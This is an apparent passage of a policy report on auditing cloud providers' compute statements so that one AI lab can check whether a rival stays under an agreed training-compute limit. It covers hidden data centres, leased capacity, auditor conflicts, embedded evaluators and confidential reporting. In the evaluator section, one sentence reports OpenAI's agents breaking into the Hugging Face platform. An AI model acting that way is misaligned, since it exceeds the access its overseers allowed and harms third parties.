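If the allegations are true, the inspectors faced the reverse of A's problem, because they were checking whether listed machines were really there, and A is looking for machines that are on no list. But a machine that has left its declared location is probably running somewhere else, and may be part of an undeclared cluster. An auditor who finds that 10,000 accelerators are missing or fake should therefore ask who has the real ones.

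The alleged scheme also involved people on both sides of the sale. According to the Department of Justice, the defendants and executives of the buyer prepared false records together to get the orders past the manufacturer's internal approval. A purchase order that matches the seller's records would normally reassure an auditor, but an auditor of B's compute could not rely on such a match if B and the hyperscaler both wanted A to believe a low figure. The auditor would have to confirm who owns the machines with somebody who has no stake in the sale.

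### Other providers and B's own machines

Even if the auditor accounts for every accelerator the hyperscaler owns, the compute statement covers only one supplier. Suppose B rents from three providers, and each reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP. All three statements are accurate and complete, and each auditor gives a clean opinion. Each total is well below the limit, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

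B may have trained three separate models without breaking its promise, but A can no longer rule out a forbidden run. If A has seen only one of the three statements, it does not know that it has reason to worry.

A therefore needs to know how many providers B uses. B is the obvious party to ask, but it has a reason to leave one out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers could share information about their customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. The providers could perhaps add up their totals without revealing them to one another, but the sum would omit any provider that did not take part.

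B's accounts may give a better clue. At 40% utilisation, 4 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 28 million accelerator-hours. At $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, that would cost B about $56 million. Their supplementary checks include financial audits, which examine whether an organisation's cash flows add up. The auditor of a compute statement could go through B's payments and ask about every supplier that might have sold it computing.

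This would require access to B's books, which an auditor hired by the hyperscaler would not normally have. It would also miss computing that B did not pay for. An investor could rent the machines and let B use them, or a provider could supply them in exchange for shares.

None of the providers' statements would cover machines that B owns. If B had 10,000 accelerators in a building of its own, it could do 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days without the work appearing in anyone's billing records. The auditor would have to look for evidence of the machines in the chip makers' records, B's purchases and its electricity bills. A could also ask B to declare its own machines and let an auditor inspect them, but that would be a second engagement with a different client.

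### Data centres that nobody has declared

Researchers have tried to find the world's AI chips from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch has identified which facilities house the chips for only 15% of the total. It concentrated on large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

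According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cluster that B needs is close to this size, and it would be harder to find if its owner disguised it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

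For A, however, the bigger gap is that a satellite cannot show who is using a data centre. B could use 10,000 accelerators in a well-known data centre under an undisclosed contract. Even for the 15.7 million chips whose owners Epoch has identified, the owner may be renting them to someone else. B would need less than 0.05% of the world's frontier AI chips to break the limit.

### Capacity leased from another operator

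A hyperscaler may also serve B with machines it does not own. Suppose it leases 10,000 accelerators from a smaller operator and rents them to B. The chip maker's records show the smaller operator as the buyer. The hyperscaler's inventory of its own equipment does not include the accelerators, and its electricity bills do not include the power they use. An auditor could account for every chip the hyperscaler bought and still miss a third of B's compute.

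The wording of the statement might also exclude the leased machines. If it covers "compute performed in the provider's data centres", the hyperscaler can leave them out without lying. Even if the statement includes them, it could carve out the smaller operator, as a SOC 2 report can, and leave that part of the total untested.

The opposite arrangement has a similar effect. The hyperscaler could rent 10,000 accelerators to a small cloud company, which rents them to B. The small company would correctly appear in the log as the customer, and the hyperscaler might not know about B.

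The labs can close part of this gap by requiring the statement to cover all the compute that the hyperscaler supplied to B, directly or through others, on any machine it owned, leased or controlled. The auditor could then look for leases in the hyperscaler's payments and for resellers in its customer list. Large resellers would have to say who used their machines, and the auditor would need the right to test their answers. Without that right, the auditor should state in the opinion how much compute went to resellers. A could ignore 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but could not conclude much about B if the figure were 5 × 10^25.

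### Ordinary fraud and organised concealment

Auditors look for fraud, but they do not usually assume that everyone is lying. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept records and documents as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise. This is sensible when most records are genuine and the people who keep them have different interests. For example, a manager who invents a sale also has to invent a customer, and the bank will have no record of the payment.

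Baker and colleagues plan for a much worse case, in which a government organises the deception and the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all take part. Much of ordinary computer security depends on trusting at least one of these parties, and several security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said the scenario differed from the threats they usually consider. As of early 2025, most of the specific technical problems it raises had received little or no research.

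A's situation falls between the two. B has a reason to cheat, and the hyperscaler may have one, but the bank, the power company and the chip maker have little to gain from B's success. Records that come directly from these outsiders are therefore better evidence than any number of documents from B and the hyperscaler. If a government wanted B to win and told the outsiders to help, an accounting firm would probably not notice.

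Organised concealment is risky because it involves people who could reveal it. For undeclared use of a known cluster, Baker and colleagues list researchers, engineers, managers and data-centre staff among these people. A secret data centre would also involve builders, suppliers and finance staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, 85 of them in core roles, not counting anyone at Microsoft, which supplied the machines.

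Suppose 50 people know about B's extra work, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64%. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 18%, so B would want to keep the group small. The 2% is invented, and the chances would not be independent in practice, since colleagues influence one another and a company can choose the people it trusts most. Relabelling a job might take only a few people at the hyperscaler, although B's own engineers would still know how large their training run was.

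Labs could give employees a safe way to speak to the auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see the claims that concern their own work, arranging regular in-person meetings with the verifier, and accepting anonymous reports. They also consider financial rewards. To discourage false allegations, the verifier would pay only after independently confirming what an employee reported. This programme needs no new hardware and could start quickly, but its effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect it to weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would then know about a secret run.

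## Who could choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

An auditor who finds that the hyperscaler logged 10,000 of lab B's accelerators under another customer's name still has to report it, and the audit firm may lose a large client as a result. Professional rules and the fear of losing a licence encourage the auditor to report the finding, but the firm's partners may discourage it. Whether the auditor reports it depends partly on who chose the firm, who pays it and who can punish it.

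### Who gains from a false figure

In a SOC 2 engagement, the hyperscaler chooses and pays its auditor, but it also wants secure systems because a break-in would drive customers away. Its customers mostly want secure systems too. A lenient auditor spares the hyperscaler some embarrassment but leaves it with a weakness that may hurt it later.

A compute statement that is too low does the hyperscaler no such harm. It hurts only A, and A did not hire the auditor.

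American and British competition authorities were already looking into partnerships between providers and labs in 2024, when Heim and colleagues warned about collusion. The ties have since grown. In November 2024 Amazon raised its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. These stakes are still large, though later funding rounds have probably diluted them. If an undeclared training run added $10 billion to B's value, a provider with a 27% stake would gain $2.7 billion, on top of the rent for the machines.

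A provider with commercial ties to AI labs might want to understate one customer's compute and overstate another's, so the auditor has to look for errors in both directions. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and rents it accelerators, but it also trains Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft has stakes in two labs that compete with each other.

The auditing firm may also have business ties to the cloud provider or the AI developer. Ernst & Young audited the 2024 accounts of both Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Deloitte audited Microsoft's. Deloitte also announced in October 2025 that it would give its 470,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. If a firm earned $3 million a year from the compute statement and $60 million from other work for the hyperscaler, a partner who upset the hyperscaler over the statement would put all $63 million at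 risk.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the best-known case, that of Arthur Andersen and the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to public companies whose accounts they audit. That ban would not automatically cover a firm that examined only a compute statement. The profession's independence rules also focus on the party whose claim the accountant examines, here the hyperscaler, so the labs would have to extend those rules to B by contract.

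### The market for cheap SOC 2 reports

Even in SOC 2, where the conflict is milder, accountants now worry that clients can buy a report with little auditing behind it. Dozens of software companies sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 audits, and some promise results within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some refer their customers to a network of firms that can. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

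A firm that depends on such referrals has to please both the company under audit, which wants a clean report, and the vendor, which wants one quickly. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source can be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". He and the other accountants in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap ones, which is a reason for some caution. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and the accountants agree that collecting evidence automatically is useful.

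In March, critics alleged that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, had supplied customers with near-identical SOC 2 reports. Delve denied it. The accusation and denial alone don't establish what Delve did, but identical reports would be a serious fault in any firm's work, because companies with different systems rarely need the same tests.

In May, the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect a sample of another firm's work, how to look for this fault, though it did not name Delve. A reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file may see a competent audit and be unable to tell that the firm used the same text for every client. The guidance says that one file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, the reviewer should compare several engagements, often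 about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably judge the work "nonconforming", meaning that it materially broke professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its finished engagements.

The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early. It already had a programme, begun in the mid-2010s, in which a specialist checks whether the peer reviewer reached the right conclusion.

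Peer review would reassure lab A only modestly. Firms normally undergo it once every three years, so a careless auditor could sign twelve quarterly compute statements between reviews. The peer reviewer would also need permission to see B's records. If the firm had only one such client, there would be no other compute engagements to compare with B's.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the method of appointment matters comes from factory pollution in India. In Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

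About half the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

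Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. They tended to report readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their emissions, presumably because the plants could no longer rely on auditors to understate them.

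The experiment cannot show which change produced the result, because the plants got all of them together. Random assignment stops a plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's contract, the central fund stops it from withholding the fee, and back-checks catch an auditor who never took the measurement. We therefore could not expect the same result from a compute scheme that copied only the central fund.

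Gujarat's back-checks would be hard to copy. An engineer can retest a chimney the following week, but B's training run will be over by the time a second auditor arrives. The second auditor would have to work from stored logs, and if the hyperscaler had altered them, would repeat the first auditor's mistake. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, enough for the researchers to see the suspicious cluster of readings below the limit. Two labs issuing four statements each would produce only eight figures a year, probably too few to show such a pattern.

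Back-checks could still discipline the auditor. Suppose a second firm repeats one engagement in five, chosen at random, and has an 80% chance of noticing if the first firm signed a figure it knew to be false. The chance of exposure would be 16% for one false quarterly opinion and 75% for eight. If a false opinion brought the first firm $5 million in future business, the penalty for exposure would have to exceed $31 million to make a single false opinion unprofitable.

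### Five ways to appoint the auditor

| Arrangement | Who names the auditor | Who pays | Who could most easily capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the provider | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, or B as its customer |
| Joint appointment | Labs A and B | Both labs | The two labs together |
| Government accreditation | Usually the hyperscaler, from an approved list | Usually the hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, or a government with a favourite lab |
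| Random assignment | A lottery | A common fund | Whoever controls the list of firms |
| Paired auditors | A names one, B and the hyperscaler the other | Each side pays its own | Each side captures its own auditor |

Appointment by the provider is the quickest to set up, since the hyperscaler already has an auditor who knows its systems. It adds little beyond an outside firm that could lose its licence. It can also distort the figure even if nobody lies. Suppose five honest firms would each estimate B's compute with a typical error of 5% in either direction. A hyperscaler that could guess which firm's methods gave the lowest result, and hired that firm, would get a figure about 6% too low on average. A true total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP would become 9.8 × 10^25, just under the labs' limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of AI developers' safety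 and security. To prevent this kind of shopping for auditors, it calls for standard terms of engagement. It also calls for firms to disclose their financial relationships, and for a waiting period when people move between industry and audit jobs.

The two labs could appoint the auditor jointly, which would give A a say. They could start with a list of five firms and take turns striking out names until one remains, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. They could then appoint that firm for two years, pay it in advance, and allow its removal only if both agree. A would become a client with its own rights under the contract, which it lacks whenever the hyperscaler is the sole client. The hyperscaler would have to sign too, because it holds the records.

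Joint appointment has a weakness when the auditor checks both labs. Finding that either one cheated would probably end the agreement, and the auditor's work with it, so the auditor has some reason to find that both complied. The labs may also share interests that conflict with those of outsiders, such as keeping a minor breach from a regulator.

A government could limit the choice to firms it has vetted. Under Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audit for export control, a provider's figures would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has similarly proposed that the government license "independent verification organisations" to test companies against set criteria for AI safety. According to CNBC (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in July includes the idea, and California has enacted two laws, one creating a framework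 for such organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight the auditors would depend on the big labs for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Accreditation screens out incompetent firms and gives the others a licence that they could lose. It doesn't by itself change who pays, and the former FedRAMP reviewer's account of GCC High suggests that accredited assessors may still leave their doubts about a client out of an official report. A government may also want a particular lab to win. If A and B were in different countries, A would have little reason to trust an auditor whose licence depended on B's government.

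If auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, the hyperscaler would neither choose nor pay its own auditor. The labs could pay a levy into the fund in proportion to the computing they rent. At $2 an hour, B's 48 million accelerator-hours cost $96 million a quarter, so a levy of 1% would raise $960,000. Pooling money to pay for inspections has a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a brewery's boiler exploded in Germany in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first TÜV. An association that insures boilers loses money when its inspectors miss a fault, but an auditor of compute statements has no such loss when A relies on a false figure, unless its contract makes it liable.

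A lottery needs enough eligible firms. If only five firms could do the work and three of them had large contracts with the hyperscaler, two would remain, and the hyperscaler could build close ties with both. Frequent draws would also waste effort, because each new firm would have to learn how the hyperscaler records its customers' use. An assignment of a year or two would be more practical, but it would give the hyperscaler more time to win over the auditor.

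Only paired auditors include someone who wants to find hidden computing. A's auditor would press for records when a neutral firm might accept an excuse for not providing them. If each auditor independently had a 70% chance of finding an undeclared cluster, the chance that at least one would find it is 91%, though it would be lower if both relied on the same logs. If the two auditors reported totals of 6.9 and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the difference would not matter, because both are well under the limit. If they reported 6.9 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, the labs would need a third expert. If that expert had to choose whichever figure was closer to their own estimate, neither side would gain much by exaggerating.

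B would dislike this arrangement most, since A's auditor would see B's records and might tell A more than the total. Two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, published tests of each other's models in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. But those models were already public, and the tests didn't require access to a hyperscaler's logs.

For two private labs starting now, appointing the auditor jointly for a fixed term looks best, because it requires no new law and no large pool of firms. The arrangement should include prepaid fees and occasional back-checks by a second firm that A alone chooses, which would make it harder for the first firm to overlook a breach to keep its job. Random assignment would be better later, if enough firms learned to do the work.

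### The dispute over evaluators at AI labs

Since September 2026, the labs have been arguing about much the same questions for "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's and assess the safety risks of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. No hyperscaler is involved, but the evaluators, like cloud providers' auditors, depend on the companies they examine.

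More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They said that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that its pay should never depend on its findings. They also wanted evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic accepted part of this in October, writing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

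Funding for this work has so far come from different sources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work of Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources" (CNBC reported both arrangements). Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other significant business.

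An auditor funded by donations may still have social ties to the companies it audits. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The field is so small that a compute auditor who hired experienced AI engineers would face the same objection.

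METR's record since then is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding was inconvenient, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though an Anthropic co-founder said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. One such report is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened its access.

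AI labs decide how much access evaluators get. Until early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space and access to internal systems, and Anthropic had no veto over their findings on risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Newer evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers need its approval to publish.

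In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the four organisations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, says that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. It also says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible and welcomed the pilot, but said its terms fell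 short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

Apollo's agreement does allow it to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A's auditor would need the same right. If the hyperscaler refused to produce the logs for one data hall, the auditor should be free to tell A, even if the missing logs were the only problem.

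All these evaluators negotiated after the labs had publicly promised access, and they had little leverage beyond the embarrassment a refusal would have caused. A and B could avoid leaving their auditor in that weak position by settling its rights before either lab starts to hold back, while each still needs the other's consent.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Even an independent auditor can be fooled. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor must assume to reach a conclusion. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice in AI, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and depends less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most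 advanced developers and consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

This scale measures something different from the "reasonable assurance" of a SOC 2 report, which an accountant can reach while taking most documents as genuine. A wants to rule out deliberate deception, so it needs assurance close to AAL-4. A compute statement covers one total, which is much narrower than a whole company's safety, so an auditor might reach a high level for it sooner, though nobody has yet shown this in practice.

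In the meantime, the auditor could list the assumptions its opinion depends on. For example, the opinion might hold only if the chip maker's sales records are complete and the hyperscaler did not alter the counters on its accelerators. A could then decide which assumptions to accept.

### Penalties and people who speak up

Ending the agreement lets A punish B only after a breach, and it hardly punishes the auditor. Courts in many American states limit negligence claims against accountants by people who were not their clients. A should therefore be a party to the engagement, or at least a named user to whom the auditor accepts liability.

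B could also deposit money that it would forfeit for a false statement. If it deposited $500 million and had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $100 million, which might not deter a lab that expected a much larger gain from one forbidden run. An arbitrator would have to decide when B forfeits the deposit, because A would profit from accusing B. The contract should set small penalties for late or missing records, because the auditor would be reluctant to report any fault if each one cost B $500 million.

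Employees may know about a breach before the auditor does, but they risk their jobs by talking. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what the company called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

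A general promise to protect whistleblowers would not have resolved that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the employees did wrong. The labs' contract should list the records that employees of B or the hyperscaler may show the auditor privately, without asking a manager. The list could include the allocation logs, the invoices and the size of training runs, and exclude the code and the model itself. Employees would then know what they could safely disclose, and B would have less reason to fear that the auditor would learn its methods.

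### Who could do the work

An accounting firm knows how to test records and resist a client's excuses, but few accountants can tell whether a cluster's utilisation figures are plausible. AI evaluators can judge the figures but lack the auditing skills. They are also scarce, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR sent two people and another organisation sent one to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that they had six days on site. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

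Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise. An accounting firm could sign the opinion and hire engineers to test the accelerators, but many of those engineers would come from the labs or hyperscalers. Koivula and Tlaie note that such people often hold shares they cannot yet sell, and that assessors may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Applying a two-year wait like FedRAMP's to individual engineers would remove some of the conflict, but their knowledge of AI clusters would be two years old when they started auditing.

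The labs' fear of leaks could make the shortage worse. Reuters reported that they had discussed barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. If ten labs each needed a team of six for half of every quarter, thirty people could do the work, with each team serving two labs in turn. If every lab insisted on its own team, the work would take sixty people, which is more than METR's entire staff and doesn't include anyone to do the back-checks.

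## What could rivals be told without exposing the customer?

An auditor who has seen lab B's logs, invoices and training jobs has to decide how much to tell lab A. This is a second way the comparison with SOC 2 fails, because a compute statement describes one customer to that customer's competitor, while a SOC 2 report doesn't have to mention any customer.

For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. A rival developer is also an outsider, but it needs a summary good enough to justify delaying its own models.

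### What one number can reveal

Suppose the hyperscaler tells A that B used 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP last quarter. A rents similar machines at similar prices, so it can estimate that B spent about $96 million on compute. It can also guess the size of B's next model. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so if B put all that compute into one run, the model would have about 760 billion parameters. B may have chosen to train a smaller model on more text, but A can still make a much better guess than before.

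A series of totals also reveals timing. If B's totals for the last four quarters were 2.5, 2.6, 6.9 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, A can infer that B completed a large run in the third. A might then bring forward its own launch to get ahead of B's.

The size of B's cluster shows what B could do next. If B goes from 20,000 accelerators to 60,000, it is probably planning something about three times as large. Cluster size can also reveal how efficiently B uses its chips. Anyone who knows the total compute, the chips' peak speed, and that B used 20,000 of them for 100 days can calculate that B's utilisation was 40%. If A manages only 33% on the same chips, it learns that B's engineers get about a fifth more out of each one.

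### Three reports on the same quarter

The auditor could tell A the exact amount of compute B used, a range of 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, or only that the total was below 10^26 FLOP. The table uses the same rule of thumb for model size.

| Report | Likely size of a single model trained with all of it | What A has to trust the auditor to do |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 × 10^25 | About 760 billion parameters | Get the figure right |
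| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | About 650 to 910 billion | Get the figure right and put it in the correct band |
| Below 10^26 | At most about 910 billion | Get the figure right, allow for error and compare it with the limit |

The band protects B less than it seems to. Under this rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, so a twofold range in compute leaves only a 1.4-fold range in model size. The single finding protects B much better, because it would be the same if the total were 2 × 10^25.

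The exact total lets A add its own margin for error and look for conflicts with other evidence, such as the size of a data centre in satellite images. If A receives only the single finding, it cannot tell how far below the limit B was and has to trust that the auditor left the agreed margin for error.

For a lab well under the limit, the single finding is the best of the three if the auditor keeps the exact total on file. A second firm could then check the total, and A could receive it two years later, when it would reveal little about B's current plans. If B's total is above 10^26, the auditor would instead have to report that no single run exceeded the limit, and that finding requires much more judgement.

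### How repeated findings narrow the figure

A single finding reveals little, but several findings about the same total can nearly reveal it. Suppose A knows that B's total was below 10^26 and asks the auditor about five more limits, halving the remaining range each time. Leaving measurement error aside, the answers would narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width.

| Limit asked about (× 10^25 FLOP) | Finding | Remaining range (× 10^25 FLOP) |
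|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not below | 5 to 10 |
| 7.5 | Below | 5 to 7.5 |
| 6.25 | Not below | 6.25 to 7.5 |
| 6.88 | Not below | 6.88 to 7.5 |
| 7.19 | Below | 6.88 to 7.19 |

A has now found B's total to within about 5%. B would never agree to five such questions at once, but A could learn something similar over several quarters if B's use stayed steady while the labs kept changing the limit. Even negotiating the limit could reveal B's approximate total. If B accepts a new limit of 8 × 10^25 but fights one of 6.5 × 10^25, A can guess that B's total lies between the two.

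Overlapping periods cause a similar leak. Because a run can span two quarters, A may want a monthly report on the previous three months. If the exact totals were 6.9 × 10^25 for January to March and 8.4 × 10^25 for February to April, A could subtract them and learn that B used 1.5 × 10^25 more in April than in January.

The labs can prevent most of this by fixing the limit and the reporting dates a year ahead and forbidding the auditor to answer other questions. The auditor should also deliver every report on its due date, because A might take a three-week delay as a sign that B was close to the limit.

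### Who may read the report and who may rely on it

Accountants often add a restricted-use clause, a paragraph naming the people a report is for. American attestation standards require one when only certain parties have access to the criteria, as would happen here if A and B kept their counting rules in a private contract. An accounting firm may let others see a report if they first sign a letter accepting that the firm owes them nothing. If A signed such a letter, it could read the compute statement but would have little recourse if the figure was wrong.

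The hyperscaler is the auditor's client and can sue for breach of contract, but a figure that is too low does not harm the hyperscaler. Its ordinary customers usually have no contract with the auditor. In New York, under the 1985 decision in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen*, a non-client can sue an accountant for negligence only if the accountant knew the report was for a particular purpose, knew that the non-client intended to rely on it, and did something that linked the two parties. A customer who only downloads a SOC 2 report might not meet the last condition. A would be safer if it were named in the statement or signed the engagement letter.

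Even then, A might recover little, because engagement letters often cap the auditor's liability. If the cap were $3 million, it would hardly compensate A for delaying a model by three months. Signing would mainly help A by letting it demand explanations and documents.

B could also sue the auditor for overstating B's compute or leaking the total. A SOC 2 auditor does not normally face claims from two competitors hurt by opposite errors. An auditor in this position may prefer vague wording, so the contract should specify the wording in advance. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among what AI auditing still needs.

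B must consent before any of this can start, because a cloud contract normally requires the provider to keep a customer's information confidential. B's contract should state what the auditor may report, who at A may read it, and what they may use it for. For example, A could agree that only its lawyers and three named managers will see the finding, and that nobody will use it to plan a product launch.

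B should not be able to withdraw its consent after seeing a bad result, because A would then receive only favorable results. The consent should last for the whole agreement, and the auditor should tell A at once if B tries to end it. B should still have a chance to correct factual errors before the report goes out, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audited companies, but no veto.

### Clean teams

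Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. They remain competitors until the deal closes, but they want to know beforehand how much the merger would save. They often use a clean team, which is a small group usually made up of outside lawyers and consultants. The team sees both companies' confidential data and passes on only agreed results. If two manufacturers buy steel from the same mill, the clean team can compare their contracts and report that buying together would save $40 million a year, without telling either manufacturer what the other pays.

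A could appoint a clean team of three outside engineers. They would read B's logs in a room at the hyperscaler's offices, question the auditor, and send A one of two sentences: "We agree that B's total was below 10^26" or "We do not agree." Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which only some members of the audit team see certain information, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

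This would remove much of the weakness of the single finding. A would still not know B's total, but people A chose would have checked the auditor's margin and arithmetic. If B trusted the team to keep quiet, this would also answer B's main objection to letting A appoint its own auditor.

That is harder to ensure than in a merger. A merger team disbands after a few months, and if the deal closes, the two companies' secrets belong to one company. A's team would see B's records every quarter for as long as the agreement lasted, while A and B remained rivals. The engineers could not forget what they had read, so the contract should bar them from advising A on its own training during the work and for a year or two afterwards. They could also reveal something by accident. If an engineer told A's chief executive that there was "nothing to worry about this time", A could infer that there had been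 something to worry about the previous quarter.

### Adding three totals without revealing them

B may rent from several providers, so A needs a finding about B's combined total across them. Three separate findings that B was "below 10^26" would show only that the sum was below 3 × 10^26. The providers may not want to show one another how much business each does with B, but they can add their totals without revealing the individual figures.

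Suppose each of the three providers supplied 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4 in units of 10^25. Each provider splits its 4 into three shares. It picks the first two at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that all three add up to 4, ignoring the hundreds. If Provider 1 picks 37 and 81, its third share is 86, because 37 + 81 + 86 = 204, which becomes 4.

| | Share for provider 1 | Share for provider 2 | Share for provider 3 | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
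|---|---|---|---|---|
| From provider 1 | 37 | 81 | 86 | 4 |
| From provider 2 | 15 | 62 | 27 | 4 |
| From provider 3 | 90 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Column sum, ignoring hundreds | 42 | 51 | 19 | 12 |

Each provider keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the shares it holds and publishes the sum. Anyone can add the published sums, 42, 51 and 19, to get 112, which becomes 12 after dropping the hundreds. B's total was therefore 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

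The method hides how the 12 divides among the providers. Provider 2 receives 81 from provider 1, but would have been just as likely to receive 81 if provider 1's total had been 1 or 9. One leak is unavoidable, because two providers who share their totals can subtract them from 12 to find the third's.

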